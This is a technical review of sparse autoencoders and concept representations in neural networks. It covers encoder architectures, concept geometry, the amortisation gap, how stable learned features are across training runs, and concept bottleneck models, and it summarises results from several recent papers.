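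The next experiment tested differences in dimension, using five clusters in a 128-dimensional space with intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 but about the same total variance. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. For the 6-dimensional cluster, k = 8 was enough, but the 126-dimensional cluster needed a k above 126. A single k therefore either fails on the high-dimensional concepts or uses far more latents than the low-dimensional ones need. The other three SAEs used more latents for higher-dimensional clusters and explained over 80% of the variance in nearly all clusters. With one setting, the number of latents SpaDE activated nearly matched each cluster's dimension.

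For a more realistic test, Hindupur and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on sentences from a small artificial grammar resembling English, with parts of speech as the concepts. SpaDE had latents with a perfect F1, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower and did best at a different level of sparsity for each part of speech. TopK needed different values of k to reconstruct different parts of speech well. If anything, the comparison favored the other autoencoders, because the team reported the best result from a range of settings for each of them but reused SpaDE's settings from the earlier experiments.

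Finally, they trained SAEs with 200 latents on DINOv2, a large vision model, using images from ten ImageNet classes. SpaDE's best latents had the highest F1 in every class, with perfect scores for a few, including tench (a fish) and French horn. SpaDE also found parts of objects, such as fins, hands and dogs' snouts. Latents in the other SAEs often fired together across several classes.

All four experiments used mutually exclusive concepts. A word in the grammar has one part of speech, and each image has one class. In ordinary text, concepts can overlap, as when a passage is in French, about football and sarcastic. Hindupur and colleagues say that latents may fire together in different patterns for such concepts. They also acknowledge that SpaDE relies on concepts being separated by distance and can produce overly specialised latents if its codes are too sparse. They present it as an example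 of matching an encoder to the data, not as the best SAE.

### Circles, onions and other shapes

Whether these restrictions matter in practice depends on the shapes of concepts in real networks. Hindupur and colleagues cite Engels and co-workers, who found that language models represent the months of the year in a circle, like the weekdays mentioned earlier. They also cite Csordás and co-workers, who found "onion" features in recurrent networks, where a vector's magnitude carries information as well as its direction.

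If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle and do not overlap too much, a line can separate any one of them from the rest, so each day is linearly separable. The broader concept "day of the week" has no single direction because it needs at least two dimensions. The circle is therefore better evidence that concepts have unequal dimensions than that linear separability fails. Linear separability does fail when values of a concept differ only in magnitude. If three values lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 along the same ray, no flat boundary isolates the middle one. TopK without biases cannot tell any of the three apart, because they have the same direction.

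Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found more such shapes in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They wrote sentences from templates in which one thing varied, such as a temperature, an age, a colour or a day, and applied PCA to the model's representations. They found smooth curves and surfaces, which they call *manifolds*. Colours, for instance, lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it. When they moved a representation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly. The model's later layers therefore respond to these shapes, so the shapes are not just a by-product of the templates or the PCA.

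An SAE can represent a curve in several ways. In what the paper calls *capture*, a small, fixed group of latents is active along the whole curve, and their activation strengths encode the position along it. In *shattering*, each latent covers its own stretch of the curve, much as short straight lines can approximate a circle. In *dilution*, many latents overlap, and no small group represents the whole curve.

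The team tested this on artificial data made by adding together points from about four known shapes at a time, such as circles, spheres and spirals. TopK SAEs came closest to capture when k was also about 4. With a smaller k, the latents covered fragments of unrelated shapes, and with a larger k, many redundant latents fired at each point. The same architecture can therefore give a compact or scattered description of a concept depending on k, which researchers usually choose for other reasons.

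Bhalla and colleagues compared five kinds of SAE on Llama, including ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK, and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. All of them needed far more latents to capture each curve than its number of dimensions would suggest, which is dilution. In most SAEs, some of the latents for calendar years responded to the last digit, so they fired on years ten apart, and others responded to the decade. Someone who looked at these latents one at a time would see many narrow detectors and probably miss the timeline.

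The boundaries between latents also differed as the theory predicts. Near the representations of the days of the week, TopK latents divided the space by angle, while the ordinary ReLU SAE's latents divided it with flat boundaries. This supports Hindupur and colleagues, whose own experiments did not include a large language model.

However, the two papers disagree about what an SAE misses. Hindupur and colleagues argue that an unsuitable architecture can hide a concept altogether. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE with a low reconstruction error must preserve the geometry somewhere in its code, so the difficulty is finding it. Both can be right, because a concept may lack a latent of its own and still be recoverable from a group of latents. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this also explains some of the variation between training runs, since a group of latents can divide up the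 same curve in many ways.

To find such groups without labels, they fitted a statistical model of which latents tend to fire together and which tend to exclude each other. This recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as an unexpected one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions worked badly, because latents on neighbouring parts of a curve can point in different directions. They call the statistical method a workaround, because latents that respond to several things muddle the groupings.

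### Concepts that need several latents

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, dispute the idea that each concept should have its own latent. They define a concept as a set of examples and allow several latents to represent it jointly, so that an input counts as having the concept only if all of them are active. For ReLU latents, this gives precise conditions. Write conv(C) for the *convex hull* of a concept C, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all its examples. In a finite dataset, suitable latents exist if and only if:

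- with one latent, conv(C) and conv(everything else) do not overlap;
- with several latents, conv(C) contains no example from outside C.

The inner clusters in Hindupur and colleagues' first experiment fail the condition for one latent because they lie inside the convex hull of the other clusters. But they meet the condition for several latents, because each latent contributes one flat boundary and together these boundaries can enclose a cluster.

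Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on similar data. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best single ReLU latent had an F1 of 0.405, but seven together reached 0.887. For TopK, F1 rose from 0.441 with one latent to 0.958 with three. So the low ReLU scores in the earlier experiment show that no single latent matched the concept, not that the SAE had lost it.

However, choosing which latents to combine required labels, because the researchers ranked the latents by their F1 on a known concept. Someone using an SAE to discover concepts would not know which seven of the thousands of latents to combine. This means that several latents can jointly represent a concept even if nobody would have found it by inspecting them.

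A group of ReLU latents that must all be active cannot pick out a concept whose examples form a shell, such as "large magnitude, in any direction", because the shell's convex hull also contains the points inside the shell. A rule that required *any* of several latents to be active could do it, but Zhang and colleagues' conditions do not cover such rules. The conditions do cover nested concepts, where an SAE may be unable to separate the examples of a broad concept from those of a narrower one inside it.

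On real data, combining latents helped by varying amounts. For DINOv3 (the successor to DINOv2) representations of the same ten image classes, combining five ReLU latents raised the F1 for tench from 0.446 to 0.768. For one-star reviews on Yelp, combining three raised it only from 0.541 to 0.590. Across the ten image classes and five star ratings, 13 of the 15 concepts had their best ReLU score with several latents. But when Zhang and colleagues compared both architectures, 12 of the 15 scored best overall with a single TopK latent. This is possible because a TopK latent switches off wherever k others outscore it, so the other latents help set the boundaries of its receptive field. A TopK latent may therefore be easier to name than a ReLU latent, even though the conditions that activate it are more complicated.

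The encoder's geometry can even make concepts appear related in ways that are absent from the data. Zhang and colleagues created partly overlapping clusters, none of which was a subcategory of another. For each cluster, they took the region where all the latents shared by its examples were active. The regions for inner clusters covered 92–95% of the neighbouring clusters further out, but the regions for outer clusters covered only 70–73% of their inner neighbours. A person reading the latents could mistake the outer concepts for special cases of the inner ones, although the pattern comes from the shape of the receptive fields.

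They also examined 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, looking for concepts such as "starts with b". For each letter, they took the most selective latent that fired on at least 70% of the tokens (words or parts of words) beginning with it. The latent matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The one for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and they thought "the letter near the start" described it better. Someone who tested such a latent only on words beginning with different letters could easily mislabel it.

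### Treating neighbouring patches as unrelated

So far, the constraints have concerned one representation at a time. Vision models usually divide an image into a grid of patches and compute a representation for each, and an ordinary SAE encodes every patch separately. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, argue that this amounts to an assumption about images. The sparsity penalty is a sum over patches,

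R(Z) = R(z₁) + R(z₂) + … + R(zₚ).

In probabilistic terms, minimising the loss is equivalent to finding the most probable codes, given a prior belief about them. A penalty summed over patches corresponds to the prior p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(zₚ), under which the concepts in different patches are independent. We can also see this without probability theory, because shuffling the patches of an image and their codes in the same way doesn't change the loss.

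In real images, though, a patch of grass usually has more grass beside it. Mencattini and colleagues found a similar pattern in DINOv2, where a patch's neighbours predicted its representation better than the same number of randomly chosen patches from the same image. If an SAE's loss ignores position, training doesn't favour one latent that covers a whole lawn over several that each cover scattered bits of it. The researchers found that latents for things like grass and staircases often failed to activate on some patches in the middle of the object.

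Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits each patch's code into two parts. An attention layer estimates the *smooth* part from the neighbouring patches alone. A second encoder then encodes what remains, such as edges and small objects. The loss penalises differences between the smooth codes of neighbouring patches and encourages the leftover codes to differ. Spatial-SAE works with ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and a variant of TopK that limits the number of active latents per batch rather than per input.

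The team first compared Spatial-SAE with ordinary SAEs on artificial images with known concepts, in 300 matched runs for each SAE type. Spatial-SAE identified the concepts present more accurately in every TopK and JumpReLU run and in 85% of ReLU runs. It reconstructed the images less accurately in every TopK and ReLU run, but more accurately in every JumpReLU run. The images contained a smooth part and a local part, as Spatial-SAE assumes, although the team generated them by a different process from the one in its theory. The team also tested an otherwise identical two-part SAE without the spatial penalty, to see how much the extra encoder helped by itself. Adding the penalty raised F1 by up to 6.9 points.

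One test on DINOv2 compared the F1 of a linear probe with that of the latent that best detected each kind of object in a collection of labelled scenes. With TopK, the best latents' F1 was 57.5% of the probe's in an ordinary SAE and 65.4% in a Spatial-SAE. A measure of how consistently latents covered regions rose from 15.5 to 25.9, but the spatial penalty rewards something close to this directly, so the F1 is stronger evidence. The Spatial-SAE's reconstruction was again worse, mostly for fine detail, so choosing by reconstruction error would have favoured the ordinary SAE, despite its more fragmented concepts.

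Spatial-SAE makes its own assumption, that concepts tend to extend over neighbouring patches. This seems reasonable for grass but less so for concepts such as "exactly one wheel". Mencattini and colleagues credit the underlying argument to earlier work on language models, where ordinary SAEs likewise treat successive words as unrelated.

### Comparing SAE concepts with labelled ones

If different SAEs find different concepts, labelled concepts could serve as a reference for choosing between them. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) proposes a way to put SAE concepts and labelled concepts in one space. An SAE has a set of directions and non-negative codes. A concept bottleneck model, which makes its predictions from labelled concepts, similarly has a weight vector for each concept and non-negative scores. In both cases, the vectors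 define a *concept cone*, the set of all vectors one can make by adding them in non-negative amounts.

Suppose an SAE has two latents with directions (1, 0) and (1, 1). A labelled concept with direction (2, 1) is inside their cone because it is the sum of the two, but one with direction (0, 1) is outside because making it would require subtracting the first direction from the second. Rocchi and colleagues regard an SAE as more plausible if a few of its latents can reconstruct each labelled concept without subtraction. They don't expect a perfect match, since an SAE should also find unlabelled concepts.

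Researchers compared six types of SAE on three vision models. On a collection of bird photographs, with ResNet-50 as the backbone, the cone of an ordinary ReLU SAE covered 73% of the labelled directions (measured by squared length), and JumpReLU did equally well. TopK covered only 25%. But a linear map from the SAE's codes to the labelled concepts' scores explained 98% of the variance for ReLU and 96% for TopK. The TopK codes therefore contained nearly all the information about the labelled concepts, even though few of the labelled directions lay near the TopK cone.

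An SAE can also have high coverage without any training. A TopK SAE with random weights covered 65% of the labelled directions in the same setting, far more than the trained one. On ImageNet with DINOv2, the random SAE covered 87% and the trained one about 1%. Random directions point every way, so their cone is very wide. Rocchi and colleagues therefore warn against using coverage alone. The trained SAE did better on their other measures. On ImageNet, for example, the linear map explained 77% of the variance for the trained SAE and 27% for the random one. The problem with coverage also weakens their finding that ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs agree best with labelled concepts, since a good part of that advantage is in coverage.

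Comparing the cones has a deeper problem, which is that the result depends on the coordinates used for h. A bottleneck model's vectors are weights, like a probe's, whereas the SAE's directions behave like steering vectors, and the two change differently when the coordinates change, as described earlier. If we multiply the first coordinate of h by ten, the SAE's directions in the example become (10, 0) and (10, 1), but the labelled concept's weights become (0.2, 1), which is outside the cone. Predicting the labelled scores from the SAE's codes avoids this problem, because the scores don't depend on the coordinates. But a linear map can combine hundreds of latents, so a good prediction doesn't show that any single latent or small group corresponds to the labelled concept.

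## Does a deeper encoder find better or more stable concepts?

An ordinary SAE has a one-layer encoder, which must pick a few active latents out of thousands in a single pass. Researchers can give the encoder more layers, or replace it with a search for the best latent activations. Both changes often make reconstructions more accurate. It is less clear whether they lead to better concepts, or to the same concepts each time the SAE is trained.

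### The amortisation gap

Before SAEs, researchers usually found sparse codes by search. In *sparse coding*, an algorithm minimises the same kind of loss as an SAE but has no encoder. It searches for each input's code from scratch, over many steps. An SAE *amortises* this search, which means that it does most of the computation once, during training, and its encoder then estimates each code in one pass. The *amortisation gap* is the difference in quality between that estimate and the best code that a search could find.

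The guess can be wrong even with the right dictionary. Suppose three latents have unit directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0. If codes cannot be negative and at most two latents can be active, every point in the plane has exactly one code. The code for d₁ + d₂ is (1, 1, 0). An obvious one-layer encoder takes the dot product of h with each direction and applies a ReLU. It correctly gives (1, 0, 0) for d₁ alone, but it gives (0.5, 0.5, 0) for d₁ + d₂, because the dot product of d₁ and d₂ is −0.5 and each latent therefore lowers the other's value by 0.5.

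No choice of weights solves this. To encode d₁ correctly at every strength, the first latent must have a bias of zero and weights w with w·d₁ = 1. To encode d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + d₃ correctly, it must also have w·d₂ = 0 and w·d₃ = 0. Adding the three equations gives w·(d₁ + d₂ + d₃) = 1, which is impossible because d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0. But an encoder with one hidden layer can compute all the codes exactly.

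O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved a general version of this. If there are more concepts than dimensions and at least two can be active at once, a one-layer encoder cannot recover every sparse code, even in cases where a search could. This result is about exact recovery in the worst case, so a one-layer encoder may still do well on most inputs. The theorem also does not give the size of the gap between the encoder and a search.

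O'Neill and his co-authors tested encoders on artificial data with 16 concepts in eight dimensions, with three concepts active at a time. They scored each encoder by the correlation between its codes and the true codes. When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, one with 1,024 hidden units scored about 0.1 higher than the one-layer encoder. When they supplied the true dictionary but not the codes, a deeper encoder did nearly 10% better, and a search that started from the SAE's codes did best.

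When the methods had to learn both the codes and the dictionary, the deeper encoder's codes were only slightly better than the SAE's, but its dictionary was about 10% better. Sparse coding did better than the SAE on both. So the encoder also affects which directions the decoder learns, and replacing the encoder after training may be too late to improve them.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) supports this with artificial data. Searching an SAE's finished dictionary did worse than sparse coding that had learned its own dictionary. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports something closer to the opposite for language models. A search on the frozen dictionary closed most of the gap between an SAE with a sparsely connected decoder and an ordinary one with as many parameters. But the first paper measured whether the methods recovered known concepts, while the second measured how well the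 reconstructions preserved the language model's predictions. A dictionary can preserve predictions well and still contain the wrong concepts. The search in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* was also about 140 times slower, at 13,000 tokens per second against 1.8 million.

### Are the concepts better?

Real representations have no true codes to compare with, so O'Neill and colleagues tested how easy the latents were to describe. They trained three methods on layer 9 of GPT-2 small, each with 16,896 latents: an ordinary ReLU SAE, an SAE whose encoder had a hidden layer of 8,448 units, and sparse coding. For 500 random latents per method, GPT-4o described each latent from the examples that activated it most. A second copy of GPT-4o then used the description to predict which new examples would activate the latent.

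The median F1 score of these predictions was 0.83 for the deeper encoder and about 0.6 for the ordinary SAE. The deeper encoder also reconstructed the representations slightly better (an error of 0.055 against 0.061) and activated fewer latents per input. However, 22% of its latents never activated, compared with 11% for the SAE.

This is a large improvement, but the amortisation gap may not be the reason for it. If it were, sparse coding should have scored at least as well as the deeper encoder, because it searches for each code, yet its median was also about 0.6. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this score to poor training, which is plausible because sparse coding had the highest reconstruction error of the three methods. They also say that the deeper encoder's advantage over the SAE still needs explaining. The descriptions came from each latent's strongest activations, so a latent could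 score well and still respond more weakly to many unrelated things.

One argument for keeping the encoder simple is that a stronger one might extract features that the model itself does not use. O'Neill and colleagues trace this concern to Bricken and co-workers in 2023. A deep probe has the same problem because it can compute a concept that the network never computed.

An SAE's linear decoder gives some protection. In the earlier example where h = (a, b) and the concept is "a differs from b", a latent for this concept would have to activate on both (1, −1) and (−1, 1). These point in opposite directions, so adding any fixed direction to the reconstruction cannot help with both, and a non-negative latent for the concept would be useless. But a deep encoder can still activate a latent under conditions that the model's next layer could not detect. In the example with three directions, neither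 a one-layer encoder nor a later neuron that computes a single weighted sum and a ReLU can recover the exact strength of d₁.

O'Neill and colleagues reply that a transformer builds its representations through many rounds of computation, so restricting the encoder to one layer seems too strict. But their argument is about how the model produces h, while the objection is about how later layers read it. The interpretability scores don't resolve the objection either, since a property can be easy to describe even if the model doesn't use it.

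Results on newer models are mixed. One alternative encoder uses *matching pursuit*, which picks the latent that best explains h, subtracts that latent's contribution and repeats this on the remainder. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), SAEs with this encoder reconstructed Gemma-2-2B's representations better than one-layer SAEs, but they did worse when a probe had to detect known concepts from a few latents, and they took much longer to train.

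### How to measure stability

A method's concepts are hard to trust if they change whenever someone repeats the training. Researchers test this by training the same SAE several times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine its initial weights. Latent 12 in one run has no particular connection to latent 12 in another, so they first have to match the latents. The *Hungarian algorithm* finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity between decoder directions. Three measures then compare the runs:

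- *Dictionary similarity* is the average absolute cosine similarity between matched directions. It is 1 if both runs found the same directions, ignoring sign.
- *Code overlap*, or intersection over union (IoU), compares which latents are active on the same input. It divides the number of matched latents active in both runs by the number active in either. If latents 1, 2 and 3 are active in one run and 2, 3 and 4 in the other, the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5.
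- *Code error* is the distance between the two codes after matching, divided by the average length of a code. It also counts differences in strength.

For an SAE with 40 active latents per input, an overlap of 0.5 means that the runs agree on about 27 of them.

Dictionary similarity is the more common measure, but it can be perfect even when the codes have no active latents in common. Suppose two runs both learn the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), with the last two scaled to length one. The representation (3, 3) is three times the first direction plus three times the second. It is also (2, 1) + (1, 2), which the other two latents produce with a strength of about 2.24 each. Both codes use two latents and reconstruct the representation exactly. If one run uses the first code and the other uses the second, dictionary similarity is 1 and code overlap is 0. A penalty on total strength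 would favour the second code (4.5 against 6), but TopK limits only the number of active latents, so it favours neither.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses the same kind of ambiguity to prove an impossibility theorem. The proof constructs a dictionary for which any continuous encoder has an equally sparse and accurate alternative that activates different latents. The dictionary is artificial, since all its directions lie in a space with only k dimensions, where k is the number of latents that may be active. The theorem therefore shows that a stable dictionary is not enough to rule out this problem, but not that trained SAEs have it.

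They also prove a positive result. Two SAEs will have nearly the same dictionary and codes if both reconstruct well, the data are varied enough, and latents that occur together point in sufficiently different directions. The last condition requires that, for some small δ,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖zD‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z built from latents that are active on either of two inputs, where D is the dictionary. The example above fails this badly, because subtracting one code from the other gives a z that is far from zero but decodes to exactly zero. When the team later checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, they found that their original assumption about varied data was too weak and had to strengthen it.

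### One step against five

Nelson and colleagues built two SAEs that differ only in their encoders. The first, iSAE, is a TopK SAE with two changes. Its latents can be negative, so it keeps the k largest in absolute size, and its loss includes a term that encourages the condition on directions. The second, iSAE-ME, replaces the one-layer encoder with five repetitions of

z ← AbsTopK(Sz + W(h − b)),

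starting from z = 0. AbsTopK is the rule that keeps the k largest values, and S is a learned matrix through which active latents raise or lower each other's scores.

The example with three directions shows why repetition helps. With a ReLU in place of AbsTopK and a suitable S, the first step gives (0.5, 0.5, 0) for d₁ + d₂, as before. The second step gives (0.75, 0.75, 0), and by the fifth step both strengths are about 0.97. The correct value is 1.

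Nelson and colleagues tested the encoders on two kinds of artificial data and two real models, the small language model Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2. In the "independent" data, the concept directions were uniformly random, and in the "clustered" data some were similar to each other. Each SAE had 4,096 latents.

| Data | Encoder | Reconstruction error | Code overlap | Code error | Dictionary similarity |
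|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, independent | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.558 | 0.933 |
| Artificial, independent | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.020 | 0.999 |
| Artificial, clustered | iSAE | 0.319 | 0.497 | 0.526 | 0.843 |
| Artificial, clustered | iSAE-ME | 0.040 | 0.873 | 0.219 | 0.932 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.256 | 0.858 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.297 | 0.797 |
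| DINOv2 | iSAE | 0.237 | 0.585 | 0.372 | 0.846 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.356 | 0.451 | 0.807 |

On artificial data, the five-step encoder is better by every measure, and on the independent data it is almost perfectly stable. On real representations, it still reconstructs better but is less stable by every measure. With the five-step encoder, two runs on Pythia agree on about 22 of 40 active latents, down from about 28. An ordinary TopK SAE has an overlap of 0.398 on Pythia, so the extra steps cancel all the stability gained from the other changes. The most stable SAE on Pythia, with an overlap of 0.631, allows negative latents but has neither the extra loss term nor the extra steps.

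The five-step encoder didn't clearly find better concepts either. On Pythia, iSAE-ME and iSAE detected known concepts about equally well (0.908 and 0.907). iSAE-ME did worse in a test of whether switching off latents can remove a misleading correlation from a probe (0.293 against 0.348).

Nelson and colleagues attribute the instability to optimisation. The five-step encoder can express everything the one-step encoder can, since setting S to zero makes all five steps give iSAE's code. On this view, it is capable of stable solutions, but training doesn't reliably reach them. Nelson and colleagues also mention that 4,096 latents may be too few for the data.

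Another explanation is that real representations have many sparse codes of about equal quality. The artificial data came from a single sparse dictionary without noise, so the runs had one right answer to converge on. In a further experiment that fits this explanation, Nelson and colleagues took the finished dictionaries and found codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, a search that also readjusts the strengths after adding each latent. On the independent data, this raised iSAE's overlap from 0.487 to 0.913, so the one-layer encoder had been limiting the overlap. On Pythia, the more thorough search made the codes less consistent, lowering the overlap from 0.526 to 0.472 even though the dictionaries were held fixed.

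One could test the optimisation explanation by training many five-step SAEs for longer and comparing only those with the lowest loss. If optimisation is the obstacle, overlap should rise as the loss falls. If the best runs have similar losses but still find different concepts, several solutions probably fit the data equally well. One could also start several five-step SAEs from the same trained iSAE, with S at zero, and see whether they diverge during training. Repeating the comparison with larger dictionaries would test whether 4,096 latents are too few.

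### Same architecture, different seeds

Even with the architecture fixed, researchers disagree about how stable SAEs are. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of latents were shared on Pythia-160M, and 30% in a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. Across nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

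Many of these unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other run was unrelated. Any single run is therefore likely to miss concepts that a person would recognise. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the representations, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

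Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They report a dictionary similarity of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and argue that researchers should treat consistency as a basic requirement. Similarity rose with how often a latent was active, from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most common. Matched latents with similar directions tended to have similar descriptions.

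Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found a similarity of only 0.54 for TopK SAEs on DINOv2. They raised it to 0.93 by changing only the decoder. They required each dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real representations (in practice, of 32,000 cluster centres), plus a small correction. The variance explained by the reconstruction fell only from 89.5% to 89.3%.

| Source | Model | Latents | Measure | TopK result |
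|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Shared latents | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Dictionary similarity | 0.80 |
| Nelson and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 4,096 | Dictionary similarity | 0.81 |
| Fel and colleagues | DINOv2 | 2,000 | Dictionary similarity | 0.54 |
| Nelson and colleagues | DINOv2 | 4,096 | Dictionary similarity | 0.84 |

Some of the disagreement comes from using different measures. If 60% of latents match at 0.98 and the rest at 0.25, the average is 0.69, but only 60% pass a threshold of 0.7, and fewer may pass if the encoder weights have to match too. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both averages and thresholded counts, which makes the difference easier to see. An average similarity of 0.54 could mean either that about half the directions recur and half are new, or that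 every direction has turned by 57 degrees. Paulo and Belrose's matches fall into a high group and a low group, which supports the first reading for language models.

But the measures can't explain the whole gap. In Song and colleagues' data, 83% of matched pairs had a decoder similarity above 0.58, which is hard to reconcile with 42% shared latents unless the SAEs themselves differ. Song and colleagues used half as many latents and trained on activations from a different part of the model. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as the number of latents grows and as more of them are active at once. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so their 0.80 is probably higher than an untuned SAE would get.

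The number of active latents may also help explain the two DINOv2 results, since Fel and colleagues' SAEs had about 200 active per input and Nelson and colleagues' had 40. The training recipes also differed, and Nelson and colleagues say that stability depends heavily on the recipe. It is unclear how the choice of activation function affects stability, since Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs, while Song and colleagues found the reverse.

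Song and colleagues explain TopK's stability with a theorem that sufficiently varied sparse data determine the dictionary, up to order and scale. To link this to training, they assume that the encoder recovers any k-sparse code from its decoded vector. The contradiction in the three-direction example also rules this out for a one-layer TopK encoder whenever there are more latents than dimensions and k is at least 2. The theorem also requires 940,800 suitable examples for their smallest experiment, which has 16 latents with three active, but they used 50,000. TopK still reached a similarity of 0.97 to the true dictionary, so the theorem can't be the whole explanation.

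Instability doesn't always mean the concepts are wrong. In another artificial experiment, Song and colleagues gave the SAE twice as many latents as there were true concepts. Each run's best-matching latents had a similarity of 0.95 to the true directions, but the similarity between whole dictionaries from different runs was only 0.77. Because there were more latents than concepts, several latents could represent the same concept, and different runs kept different ones.

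Equally, stability doesn't always mean that the data determined the concepts. In Fel and colleagues' published pseudocode, each direction starts at a cluster centre, so runs that share the centres begin with the same dictionary. Some of the 0.93 may come from this. Paulo and Belrose give a similar warning about Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. Its SAEs all started from the same seed, which probably helped another team match latents between layers. Fel and colleagues' dictionaries also contain nearly identical directions (cosine similarity up to 0.97), and near-duplicates make codes ambiguous. Fel and colleagues did not measure code overlap, so it is unclear whether the codes are as stable as the dictionaries.

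Runs may also disagree less than a comparison of single latents suggests. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that latents that don't reappear in other runs still span, as a group, a subspace that does. Bhalla and colleagues' work on curves would suggest the same. Applying the paper's subspace test to iSAE-ME would show whether its runs find different structure in Pythia's representations or divide the same structure differently.

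## What changes when the concept map is trained together with the model?

The probes and sparse autoencoders discussed so far use activations from a frozen backbone. Under joint training, we learn much less from knowing that the map is linear, because the backbone can learn non-linear transformations itself. Joint training can also cause leakage, which makes it less clear what the concept scores mean.

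### Moving a layer into the backbone

Suppose a concept map with one hidden layer reads a backbone B. Leaving out biases, its scores are

c = Wφ(VB(x)),

where V and W are weight matrices and φ is the activation function. Now define a second backbone, B′(x) = φ(VB(x)). Then

c = WB′(x).

The scores are the same for every input, and the concept map is now linear only because the boundary between it and the backbone has moved.

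This boundary matters when the backbone is frozen, because B′ contains a layer that researchers fitted to the concept labels and is therefore no longer the network under study. Under joint training, the labels also shape B, so neither backbone is a network trained without them.

In the earlier exclusive-or example, where the concept is "a differs from b", a linear map on a frozen backbone gets at most 75% of cases right. If the backbone is trained with the map, it can learn to compute |a − b| in its last layer, and a linear map then gets 100% right. A linear map's success in a jointly trained model is therefore little evidence that the network would have encoded the concept linearly without joint training.

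The two descriptions compute the same function, but anyone who probes or edits "the representation" must still choose between B(x) and B′(x), which can hold different information. With V = (1, −1) and a ReLU, for example, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both become 0, so they can't be told apart from B′(x). The choice also matters if another output uses the representation directly, because moving the boundary changes that output's input.

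Training can also use different learning rates for different layers. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) trained concept layers jointly with CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a shared space. They used a learning rate of 0.00001 for CLIP but started the new layers at 0.01 or 0.1. An extra hidden layer would therefore start with a learning rate at least 1,000 times higher if they counted it as part of the map rather than part of CLIP. The weight of the concept loss also matters, because with a small weight the backbone will mostly learn whatever helps with the main task, wherever the map begins.

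### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model predicts from concept scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) builds such models by resizing a layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per labelled concept. Everything up to that layer is the concept encoder g, so here the concept map includes the backbone. A label predictor f then predicts the label from the scores, giving f(g(x)).

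One task was to grade arthritis from knee x-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. The other was to identify 200 bird species from photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The label predictor was a three-layer network for the x-rays and a single linear layer for the birds.

They compared three ways of training. Let L_C be the error on the true concepts c, and L_Y the error on the true label y.

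- *Independent* training minimises L_C(g(x), c) and L_Y(f(c), y) separately, so f learns from the true concepts.
- *Sequential* training minimises L_C(g(x), c) first, then keeps g fixed and minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- *Joint* training minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c) over both f and g.

Joint training approaches ordinary training without concepts as λ approaches zero, and sequential training as λ grows. Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best label accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds. The x-ray errors below are root-mean-square errors, and the grades run from 0 to 3.

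| Training | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network, linear probes for concepts | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

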